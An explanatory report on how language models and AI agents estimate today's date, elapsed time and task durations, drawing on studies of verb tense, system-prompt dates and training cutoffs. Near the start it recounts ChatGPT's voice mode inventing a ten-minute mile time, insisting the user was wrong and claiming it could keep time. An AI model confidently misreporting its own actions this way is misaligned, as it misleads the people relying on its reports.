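# How language models and AI agents estimate the current date and elapsed time without a clock

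## What a language model can observe about time

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and it has no clock. When a chatbot such as ChatGPT gives today's date, or an AI system reports that a job took it twenty minutes, the answer comes either from the text it received or from a guess based on its training. In this report, *wall-clock time* means time as measured by an ordinary clock outside the computer, and *elapsed time* means the wall-clock time between two events, such as two messages or the start and end of a task.

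In late November 2025, The Verge reported that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers when people asked it the time. OpenAI can connect ChatGPT to a system clock, and does so through features such as web search, according to Slashdot's summary, *Why Can't ChatGPT Tell Time?* (2025). But each clock reading takes up some of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. ChatGPT presumably read a clock for some of its answers and guessed the others.

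A TikTok creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile, then told it to stop a few seconds later. It gave his time as more than ten minutes and told him he was the one who was wrong, according to Futurism's *Caught Out*. The podcast host Laurie Segall showed the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in an interview that Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) covered on 10 April. Altman called it "a known issue", said the voice model had no tools for starting a timer, and guessed that a working version was "maybe another year" away. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start a Timer* reports that when Husk played this answer to ChatGPT, it still said it could keep time. It then timed his next mile, which he also ended almost immediately, at 7 minutes 42 seconds. In Tom’s Guide's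 *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, the voice mode confirmed a 10-minute timer for cookies, but no alarm had gone off half an hour later.

Both of Husk's times are believable for an amateur runner, which is a clue to where they came from.

### How a model runs

During pre-training, developers feed a model a very large amount of text and adjust its billions of parameters until it predicts the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) well. The result is a *base model*, which *post-training* then turns into an assistant. The *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered the model's training data. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, even if a company goes on serving the model for a year.

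To put the model to work, software assembles one long text. First usually comes the *system prompt*, which the operator places before the conversation and which may state the date. Then come the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. From all this the model computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again. In symbols, each step computes

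P(next token | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ; *θ*)

where the *x*'s are the tokens so far and *θ* stands for the fixed parameters. There is no term for time. The model does receive the order of the tokens, so it has a before and an after, but a position is only a count. Token 501 follows token 500 whether a millisecond or a weekend lay between them.

An *agent* is a model that works through repeated steps and tool calls, together with the software that runs it, called the *harness*. A *tool call* is a request by the model, such as to run a command or a search, that the harness carries out before adding the result to the text. The *transcript* is the record of messages, reasoning and tool results that the model can read back, and it is the model's only source of information about what happened earlier in the job. If a command runs for forty minutes and prints only "done", the transcript gains that word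 but doesn't show how long the command took.

### Why a pause leaves no trace

Suppose a user writes "The bread is in the oven" and later "Is it ready?" Whether the gap is two minutes or two hours, the model receives the same tokens in the same order, so it computes the same probabilities for its reply. A more capable model couldn't distinguish the two cases either, because the text is identical. The text would have to include a clue, such as a *timestamp* (a date and time attached to a message, file or log entry) or the user mentioning that the kitchen smells of smoke. The harness can add timestamps or a clock, though models do not always use them well.

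The length of the text a model has written gives some indication of how long the writing took, since longer text generally takes longer. But converting tokens to seconds requires knowing the model's speed, which varies. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on an A100 (a data-centre chip), 8 seconds through a company's online service with network delay, or 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card running a compressed copy of the model. Those speeds are 50, 25 and 10 tokens a second, and the model can't tell from the prompt which one applies. Some providers also offer a single model at more than one speed, and a server's speed changes with how many requests it processes together. Even a model that had somehow learned its own speed in training could therefore be wrong about it after a change of hardware.

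This account needs a qualification for voice. ChatGPT's older voice modes worked in turns. A small program used silence to detect when the user had finished, then passed the speech to the model as a separate piece of audio. Under that design, Husk's "start" and "stop" would have arrived as two pieces, with the run between them left out. OpenAI replaced the design in July 2026. Its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that listens and speaks at once, decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or call a tool, and can "maintain a better sense of time".

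*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI in six months* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that, in their voice system, short slices of sound called frames stream into the model continuously, and each one has to arrive on schedule. Silence therefore takes up input too, so a model that receives frames at a steady rate could in principle count them to estimate elapsed time, though Uberti and Malkani do not say that it does. Late data need not distort the count much, because the transport software stretches the sound to cover a gap and then speeds it up until it is back in step with real time. The count is less reliable in long calls. When a conversation outgrows the model's limit, the system compacts the earlier part, which probably removes some of the evidence of how long that part lasted.

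Short countdowns have probably improved, but it is hard to establish whether the timer now works because none of the following accounts checks it against a stopwatch. At the launch, the Hungarian news site Qubit's *A ChatGPT új hangmódja már tényleg olyan, mintha egy sci-fi film AI-jával beszélgetnél* (2026) stated that the new mode can sense time passing and will run a 20-second countdown while the coffee brews, but it gave no measured result. *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that Husk, who tried the new model on the day it came out, asked it how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen" (it answered two; there are four), which does not test timing. By September 2026, ChatGPT Voice could call tools and act through connected services such as calendars, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Voice can now check your email, manage your calendar, search Slack,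 and use GPT-6*. This partly removes the obstacle Altman had named, although the article does not mention timers.

### Three separate questions

"Can a model tell the time?" combines three questions that call for different evidence: what today's date is, how much time has passed, and how long a task will take.

A date in the system prompt gives a model the current date but does little to help it estimate elapsed time or how long a task will take, because the date is written once at the top of the conversation and doesn't advance. Two timestamps give the time elapsed between them, even if the clock behind them is set to the wrong year. A model can't read the time a task still needs from any clock, because that depends on how much work remains and how fast it will go. A good score on one of these estimates is therefore weak evidence about the others. The table lists what a text-based model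 has to work with.

| Information | Does the model have it? | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| What the world was like before the training cutoff | Yes, from training text | Today's date |
| The current date and time | Only if someone writes it into the text | Today's date |
| How long tasks take people | Yes, from training text | How long this will take |
| Its own generation speed | No | Time passed; how long this will take |
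| Time already spent generating | No, though the length of the text is a rough stand-in | Time passed |
| Time spent waiting for a user or a tool | No, unless timestamps record it | Time passed |

The third and fourth rows suggest that a model knows a lot about how long tasks take people and nothing about its own speed, so it should mistakenly give human-scale estimates for its own work. Garikaparthi tested this with 68 tasks that ranged from a "hello world" program to a regular-expression engine and took the models between 1 and 90 seconds. Before each task, Garikaparthi asked the model how many seconds it would need, then timed it from request to finished response. The median estimate was 6.11 times the true duration for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.60 times for the older GPT-4o. Both tended to predict tens of seconds, or minutes, for work that took less than ten seconds. Husk's mile looks like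 the same mistake, with the model giving a typical human figure instead of a measurement. But two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated their times, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration, and the human-scale explanation doesn't obviously explain their errors.

Garikaparthi also tested whether the larger models had only the units wrong and could still tell long tasks from short ones, by asking which of two tasks would take longer. The models were nearly always right on randomly chosen pairs. On 26 pairs chosen so that rules of thumb would fail, they scored between 46% and 58%, which is about chance. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 pairs right when the task labelled as harder finished sooner. That last result is weak evidence, because there were few pairs, and in one the tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

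The easy pairs suggest that the models can judge which of two jobs is bigger when the difference is large. Both OpenAI models are older than the GPT-6 models now in ChatGPT. Newer models may guess better, but they would still be guessing at a speed the prompt does not state.

### Scoring an estimate

An error of ten minutes is large for a five-minute task but very small for a two-day one. The scores used here therefore start from the ratio of the estimate to the true duration.

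*Typical deviation* is the geometric mean of the factor by which estimates miss the true duration in either direction. For *n* tasks with estimates *e* and true durations *d*,

typical deviation = exp[ (1/*n*) Σ |ln(*e*/*d*)| ]

A perfect set of estimates scores 1. *Bias* is the same formula without the absolute-value bars, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. A bias above 1 means the estimates are too long on average, a bias below 1 means they are too short, and a bias of 1 means they are neither.

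Take two tasks that each last 20 minutes, and estimates of 10 and 40 minutes. The first estimate is half the true duration and the second is double. Each misses by a factor of 2, so the typical deviation is 2. The bias is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, which is to say none. (An ordinary average would give 25 minutes and suggest a lean towards overestimating, which is one reason to work with ratios.)

The *slope* measures how one duration scales with another on logarithmic axes. Here it is the *b* in the best-fitting line ln *e* = *a* + *b* ln *d*, where *e* is the estimate and *d* is the true duration. Unlike the two scores, the slope shows whether the estimates respond to the task at all. A slope of 1 means the estimates grow in proportion to the true durations. With a slope of 0.5, a task that takes four times as long gets an estimate only twice as long.

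A model that always answers "90 minutes" has a slope of 0. On tasks of 30, 90 and 270 minutes, it does reasonably well on the other measures, with a bias of exactly 1 and a typical deviation of about 2.1, even though its answers give no information about how long each task took. A model whose every estimate is six times too long has a far worse typical deviation, 6, but its slope is 1, and anyone who knows about the error can correct the estimates by dividing by six. The slope is undefined when all the tasks are the same length, as with the two 20-minute tasks above.

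Garikaparthi scores the models differently, using the median ratio, which works much like bias, and correlation, which measures how closely estimates follow true durations but not how steeply they rise with them. The results show why one number is not enough. When OLMo3-7B was asked after each task how long its response had taken, its median ratio was 0.94, close to perfect, but Garikaparthi found no correlation between its estimates and the true times and attributed the match to coincidence. Its estimates before the tasks were 1.15 times the true duration on trivial tasks and 1.79 times on easy ones, but fell to 0.39 times on very hard ones. If the harder tasks also took longer, a slope well below 1 would produce roughly this pattern.

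## The current year a model learns in training

A chatbot with no date in its prompt still implies one when it names the current prime minister or chooses between "was" and "will be" for a recent election, and it has to give a year if the user asks for one. Its only guide is its training text, which comes from many different years and is often undated. For example, a 2014 page about "the latest iPhone" may contain nothing to show that the phone is now old.

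### Facts from earlier years

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found in *Set the Clock* that when a question doesn't mention a date, models usually answer from facts older than the newest ones they saw in training. They asked several models 20,148 undated questions drawn from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared each reply with the correct answer for every year. Replies from Llama 2, an open model from Meta with a training cutoff of September 2022, best matched the answers for 2019. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happens because recent facts appear less often in the training text, since people have had less time to write about them online.

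The researchers also tried to get the model to answer as of a later year, 2022. They scored its replies from 0 to 100 by how far the words overlapped with the correct answer for that year. The largest Llama 2 started at 17.2. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples, raised the score to 27.4. *Fine-tuning* (further training on a small, chosen set of examples) with 5,000 questions and their 2022 answers raised it from 17.2 to 27.9, a gain of 62%, even though the questions never mentioned a year. A version fine-tuned on answers from 2010 scored 2.8 times as high for that year as the original model.

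Two checks suggest that fine-tuning did not just teach the model new facts. Scores rose no more on test questions that resembled the training questions than on the rest, and training on answers from random years did not make the model's answers more current. Fine-tuning seems mostly to have changed which of several remembered answers the model gave. Still, with a score of 27.9, most of its answers were wrong for 2022. Zhao and colleagues also did not know exactly what text Llama 2 had been trained on, so they couldn't distinguish facts it had failed to use from facts it had never seen.

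A date estimated from Llama 2's facts would be about three years before its cutoff, and grammar is a better guide to the date.

### A year in the choice of verb

The most detailed study of the question comes from a group at Stanford University, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* Their first test, the associative task, gives a model the fragment "In 1960 there" and looks at the probabilities for the next word. For 1960 the model should favour "was" or "were". For 2040 it should favour "will". Somewhere in between, the preference switches, and the *associative current year* is the year of the switch:

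associative current year = the first year *y* for which P(past | "In *y* there") < P(present or future | "In *y* there")

The test compares the combined probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". Suppose a model gives the past forms 60% and the others 35% after "In 2022 there", but 40% and 55% after "In 2023 there". If the past forms also led in every earlier year, the model's associative current year is 2023. The test groups present and future forms because English often uses one for the other ("In 2025 there is an election scheduled"). In every model, the five words together received more than 90% of the probability on average, so the test covers most of what a model might have written.

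The test suits base models, which continue text and may not answer a question. Across 13 of them, with 1 billion to 20 billion parameters, the associative year missed the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It was right for four models, one year off for seven and two years off for the other two. An older method, which looks for the period whose text the model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years on the same models.

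The average error of 0.85 years makes the test look slightly better than it is. All 13 cutoffs fall in either 2020 or 2023, so answering "2023" every time would give an average error of only 1.15 years. The test's separation of the two groups is better evidence that it works. It placed the five models with 2020 cutoffs at 2019 or 2020, and the eight with 2023 cutoffs between 2021 and 2024. A single date can also oversimplify a model's cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding cutoffs, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training.

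Adding a month to the fragment reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose switch came in January 2029, five years late. The other twelve models were off by less than five months on average.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found the same switch from past to present tense when they replaced "In 1960 there" with six other openings, such as "In the magic show in 1960, there magically". They also put the verb before the year, comparing "The mood was celebratory in 2019" with "The mood is celebratory in 2019", and report the same shift. This last check is harder to interpret because the probability of both versions rose towards the cutoff and then dropped sharply. The result may partly reflect how often each year appears in text.

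Two tests that replaced the year with facts failed. In one, the fragments named an event, such as "During the Edward Snowden NSA surveillance revelations, there". The models preferred the past tense for every event, even the 2028 Olympics. In the other, van Adrichem and colleagues asked base models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the Summer Olympics. The models gave the answer current at their cutoff only 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time, much as Zhao and colleagues would have predicted. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that a model sees years next to verbs constantly and any single fact far less often.

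### Where the switch comes from

Van Adrichem and colleagues needed a model with public training text so they could connect the switch to that text. They used OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, which have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and belong to OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2's pre-training has two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, better-quality mix.

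A strict count of the training text included only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs, while a loose count included any sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. Applying the switching rule to these counts gives the year the text implies, without using a model. The strict count gave 2020 for a sample of the first stage and 2024 for a sample of the second, and the loose count gave 2017 and 2023. The models' associative year also moved later between the stages, from 2021 to 2023 for OLMo2-1B and from 2022 to 2024 for OLMo2-7B. It was fairly steady within each stage and stayed the same through post-training.

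This is good evidence that the switch depends on the training text, but it does not come from a controlled experiment. The text in the second stage differed from that in the first in quality as well as dates, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not pre-train a model on text with altered years.

The counts may also explain why eight of the nine misses were too early. People mostly write about a year in the past tense once it is over. By December 2023, people had written about 2022 in plans and forecasts for years, but had looked back on it for only twelve months. For a model with that cutoff, present and future verbs could easily still outnumber past ones for 2022, which would put the switch a year before the cutoff. Three Llama 3 models with a December 2023 cutoff did switch at 2022.

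### The answer to a direct question

In the second test, the declarative task, Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models directly for the current year. They wrote ten prompts for base models, such as "Today, the year is", and ten matching ones for post-trained models, such as "As of today, what is the year?" They took the model's most probable reply to each prompt. The *declarative current year* is the average of the ten replies, rounded to a whole year.

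Base models did badly when asked directly for the current year. At the end of pre-training, OLMo2-1B's replies averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and OLMo2-7B's averaged 2016 with a standard deviation of nearly 4. The models gave only about 6% probability to the years they named. OLMo2-1B's replies were too scattered for their average to be a useful estimate. Yet the same two models switched verb tense at 2023 and 2024, so they had learned information about the cutoff that the direct question didn't bring out.

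The models' answers became consistent during *supervised fine-tuning*, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations. Afterwards both models answered 2023 on every prompt, with an average probability above 50%, and later steps changed little. 2023 was also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples, so the models may have picked it up from them, or the change may have come from learning to answer questions.

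To separate the effect of learning to follow instructions from the effect of the years in the training examples, Van Adrichem and colleagues retrained OLMo2-1B on altered examples. In the first experiment, they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no four-digit years. The resulting model gave a year on nine of the ten prompts, and the year was always 2021. A control model trained on the unaltered examples answered 2023. The retrained model assigned its answer a probability of 19%, compared with 47.5% for the control. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but not correct. The 2021 presumably came from pre-training.

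The second experiment kept all the examples but shifted the four-digit numbers in them by a fixed amount, including some that weren't years. It used eight versions, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The direct answer followed the shift exactly in seven versions and was off by one year in the eighth. The model whose examples were shifted 200 years forward answered 2223.

The verb tenses mostly did not follow the shifts. All four backward shifts left the associative year at 2020, whether the target was 2017 or 1988, and the shift of 200 years left it at 2022. The three smaller forward shifts put the switch between tenses in about the right place, at 2029, 2040 and 2050 for targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, but the overall pattern of tenses was badly wrong. Van Adrichem and colleagues scored each model's pattern against a perfect switch at the target. A perfect score is 0, and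 a model that gave both tenses even odds in every year would get 0.69 (assuming natural logarithms, as is usual). The three models scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model could still have a single internal notion of the present that the two tests measure differently. To check, van Adrichem and colleagues looked at OLMo2-7B's internal activity.

As a model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A *direction* is a fixed way of combining those numbers into a single value. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched for a direction that controls tense. They ran the model on two prompts, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there", then replaced the direction's value in the first run with its value from the second and left everything else unchanged. If the model then continued the first prompt with "will",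 the direction controlled tense. They found a direction that had this effect at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22 of 32.

Most of the control tests gave the expected results. A random direction succeeded only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where both years call for the same tense anyway, and the search found nothing in a model with random weights. Copying the reading from phrases such as "In Amsterdam there" had little effect in most layers, but in a few it changed the tense up to 46% of the time. Copying it from a sum such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" worked more than 90% of the time in some early layers and less often in later ones. Apparently, the early layers treat any number that looks like a year as a year, and the later layers use the context.

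The direction encodes whether a given year calls for the past tense. The model doesn't need to store "it is now 2024" anywhere to do this, and it may not store it.

For prompts that ask for the date directly, van Adrichem and colleagues used a less precise method. They switched off parts of five neighbouring layers at one token and measured how much the model's preference for a decade ("202") changed. They tested four wordings, with ten variants of each. Results were consistent across variants of the same wording but differed between wordings, with "What is the current year?" and "Date today:" depending on different tokens and layers. The most influential token was often the first in the prompt, whatever it was, probably because models are known to direct a lot of attention there. When they applied the same method to the tense prompts, the year itself had a noticeably large effect.

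They conclude that the two answers rely on different mechanisms. Their evidence for a link between year and tense is stronger than their evidence that direct answers lack a shared pathway. They ran the finer search for a direction only on the tense task, so the knockouts may have missed such a pathway. Models do contain other time-related structure. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that a small Llama model's activity reflects the order in which it learned things, and Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, traced year-specific facts in Llama 2 to a few components.

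### Trying to move both years

The easiest way for a company to try to update a model's sense of the present after training is to state the year in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues used "The current year is [year]" with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. If the prompt gives 2058, the model should answer 2058 as the current year and continue "In 2040 there" with the past-tense "was".

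After fine-tuning that included a system prompt with the year 2023, OLMo2-1B was asked directly for the current year. It gave the year stated in its prompt in 94.6% of cases and missed by less than half a year on average. Its associative year, the one implied by its verbs, matched the stated year in only 1.7% of cases, or about 6 of 351. Those matches were probably chance, since the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, and some of the stated years fall in that range. A version fine-tuned without the system prompt answered the direct question correctly about half the time and did no better on verbs.

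They also tried *weight editing*, which changes selected parameters directly instead of training on examples. One edit targeted the stated year as if it were a single fact, and another targeted the links between many years and their tenses. The table compares the methods on the same eight target years, from 1988 to 2223.

| Method (OLMo2-1B) | Direct answer exactly right | Verb switch exactly right |
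|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt, after practice | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Editing the stated year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Editing the year–tense links | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The last edit also put the other three verb switches within six years of their targets, so the associative year can move, though it takes an edit aimed at it. That edit left the direct answer at 2022 or 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues do not report making both edits to one model, which seems the obvious next experiment. Many of the direct answers rest on fewer than ten replies because the models sometimes gave no year. Even finding ten prompts that OLMo2-1B would answer with a year both before and after fine-tuning took considerable effort.

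Results from one small model family might not hold for others, so van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system-prompt test on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

| Model | Direct answer matched | Verb switch matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
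| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

These results are less consistent than the ones for OLMo 2. The prompt didn't reliably move both years in any model. The split is clearest in two Qwen models, whose direct answers were all correct but whose verbs almost never matched the target year. Still, a prompt can move the associative year in some models. It did so for more than half of the targets in the largest Qwen model, and in two of the smaller models the verbs matched more often than the direct answers did. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Gemma model did worse on both measures than the one less than half its size. The percentages also understate how far the verbs moved, because a switch that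 moved 30 years but stopped one year short of the target counts as a failure.

### What this means for a large assistant

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. Their results may not apply to the big commercial assistants, which get far more post-training. The test is also hard for outsiders to run on those assistants, because it needs the probabilities of particular words after a sentence fragment. A wrong tense after "In 2027 there" would do little harm by itself. The result matters for assistants only if a stated date changes what they say about the date but not the assumptions behind their other answers.

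Some evidence for this comes from larger models in the reverse situation, where researchers tell a model to forget recent events. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 to answer as if their training had ended earlier. When a question was directly about something that had changed since then, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When the later event mattered only indirectly, they switched about 19.2% of the time. In one such indirect case, a model told that its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them.

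Accuracy on indirect questions depends on both the model and the prompt. Models trained in step-by-step reasoning did much better on them in the same study, at about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for OpenAI's o3. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-4o's correct answers on such questions from 50.5% to 64.6% by having it restate its supposed cutoff in one short sentence before answering. Telling it to think step by step lowered them to 25.1%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up events it was supposed to ignore.

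Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used a more sensitive measure. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on events from their training data than on later events. The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between the two. Reasoning models had larger gaps than the others, even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything after the supposed cutoff. These findings need not conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who counted how often models changed their answers. A model can change its answer while what it knows still affects the probabilities it gives, and Li and colleagues could detect that effect.

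An assistant in everyday use has to treat its knowledge as out of date, rather than suppress any of it. The evidence on how well assistants do this is mostly anecdotal. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it denied that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reported that the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. The model apologised once it could look things up.

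The forum post *Gemini's hypothetical present* (2026) gives a closer parallel to the split between stated year and habit. It quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning from sessions in February 2026. In one session, the model's reasoning cited the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing it with an invented scenario. The model still nearly always reached a reasonable answer. The date shaped its reply even while its reasoning treated 2026 as fiction. However, the examples are one user's selection, and they show reasoning text rather than verb tense.

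Other habits seem easier to correct. In a May 2025 support thread, *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), a programmer complained that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches. The prompt contained no date, and telling the model the date seemed to help. Such a correction may not last, however. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri et al., 2026) found that when a conversation concerns some other period, models tend to drift back towards present-day assumptions, and more so the longer the conversation goes on.

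Experiments that state the year are probably more relevant to commercial assistants than experiments that don't. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's servers add the current date to GPT-5.1's instructions even when a developer leaves the system prompt empty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested nine open models on questions unrelated to time, varying only the date in the system prompt, from 1 January to 31 December 2024. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school mathematics. No date was consistently better than any other, and in the one model where they checked, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy by about as much. Some apparent responses to the date may therefore be responses to any change in the prompt. For this reason, it is better to test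 many target years, as van Adrichem and colleagues did, before drawing conclusions from one.

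## Estimating today's date from the end of the training data

A model with no date in view can still estimate one. Its knowledge stops somewhere, and today must be later than that. The estimate starts from the point where the model's knowledge seems to end, corrects it, and adds the time that usually passes before someone asks:

today ≈ *E* + *c* + *r* + *u*

Here *E* is the month in which the model's knowledge seems to end, and *c* corrects for the error in *E*. *r* is the delay between the training cutoff and the model's release, and *u* is the delay between the release and the question.

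### Finding the cutoff from outside

Verb tense gives a base model's cutoff to within about a year, as described above. An older method uses *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*n*) Σ ln P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ]

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model's perplexity is usually lowest on text it has seen often.

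Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) turned this into a dating method in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured a model's average perplexity on each month's versions. The month with the lowest perplexity was the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

The method worked on three models trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest for about that month. The method failed on RedPajama, whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 but whose perplexity was lowest for mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because a 2023 crawl still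 picks up pages that copied Wikipedia years earlier. Developers try to delete duplicates, but copies that differ only in spacing or footnote numbers get through. The Pile's makers avoided this problem by including their March 2020 copy three times, which outweighed the older ones.

The method is less accurate on newer models, which learn from much more web text. In the comparison by van Adrichem and colleagues, perplexity dated the five Pile models six months too early and the eight later models about four years too early on average. It estimated a cutoff of September 2018 for OLMo2-7B, whose actual cutoff is December 2023. Perplexity finds the date of the typical copy in the training data, but a model estimating today's date needs the date of the newest one.

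### Why the last months look thin

Asking a model about events month by month gives a date closer to that of its newest training text, but people have had less time to write about recent events. Suppose an event produces 100 web pages in its first month and 20 in every month after that (invented numbers). At the training cutoff, an event from two years earlier has 580 pages and one from the final month has 100, about a sixth as many. The model is therefore less likely to recall the recent event, and its knowledge appears to fade out before the data stops.

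*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this fading in current models. It used 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts that first became public in that month. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's monthly scores that stays at a high level, falls in a straight line, then stays at a low level. The decline lasted three months for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, seven for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and eight for GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku's decline ran from October 2025 to June 2026, its published cutoff, so all of it fell within the period its training data covers.

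Harder questions in later months could have caused the same pattern. To check, Li and colleagues gave the questions to four Qwen models released before the period under test. The Qwen models' average accuracy fell by 3 to 5 percentage points between the first and last four months, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 47 points.

*LLMLagBench*, which asks 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, suggests why such a control is needed. At least 13 of the models it tested, from nine developers, show a drop in February 2023, although their published cutoffs run from 2023 to 2025. Separate training stages are unlikely to be the cause, because all nine developers would have had to change their data in the same month. A change in the questions or in news coverage seems a better explanation. A model's last drop is therefore the one to use for *E*.

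The size of the correction depends on where in the decline *E* falls. For Haiku 5.5 it would be eight months from the start of the decline and zero from the end. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its low level in February 2025, though Anthropic gives July 2025 as the end of its training data, so even the end of the decline came five months early. (Resampling the questions moved that February estimate anywhere from July 2024 to April 2025.)

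Published cutoffs aren't a perfect standard either. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol reached its low level four months after the cutoff OpenAI had published for it, and GPT-6 Astra two months after. OpenAI also states that it collected some of Astra's training data no later than 6 August 2026, so the data may include text from after the stated cutoff of 30 April.

### What models report about their own cutoffs

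Unlike researchers, a model in a conversation can't check its answers against a set of correct ones. It has to estimate where its training data ends from which events seem familiar, or from a cutoff date it learned in training.

*LLMLagBench* asked models for their training cutoffs and compared the answers with the dates published by their developers. Of the 23 models with a published cutoff, six gave the right month and the other 17 gave an earlier date. At least nine were early by a year or more. xAI's Grok 4 was 13 months early, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models answered September 2021, almost three years before their published cutoff of July 2024.

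A shortage of recent training data can't explain an error of three years. September 2021 was the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and many of its replies quoting that date are on the web, so the GPT-OSS models may have repeated a common sentence. The six correct answers, four of which came from Meta's Llama models, don't show good self-knowledge either, because a developer can teach a model its cutoff in post-training.

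A model may also have learned more about recent months than its answers show. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on facts from January to September 2026. When it had to choose one of four options, it was right 53.8% of the time. When it could also answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time and was right on 98.4% of the remaining questions. If it guessed at random in the first test whenever it hadn't learned the answer, a score of 53.8% means it had learned about 38% of the answers. That is roughly ten times the share of questions it answered when "I don't know" was an option. A model that estimated its training cutoff from the latest fact it would state confidently would therefore place the cutoff too early.

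But underclaiming doesn't always shift the end date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models knew about dated US financial facts with what they said they knew. GPT-5 said it did not know some facts from before its knowledge ended, but it picked the right value for 75% of them, compared with about 27% by chance. It underclaimed throughout the period, so its claims of knowledge still stopped in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter as its actual knowledge and its published cutoff.

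Llama 3.3 70B erred in the other direction. Its accuracy on these facts fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, but its answers still indicated knowledge of them up to early 2023. Financial figures may be an unusually hard test, since *LLMLagBench* found this model's last drop in performance on news questions in September 2023.

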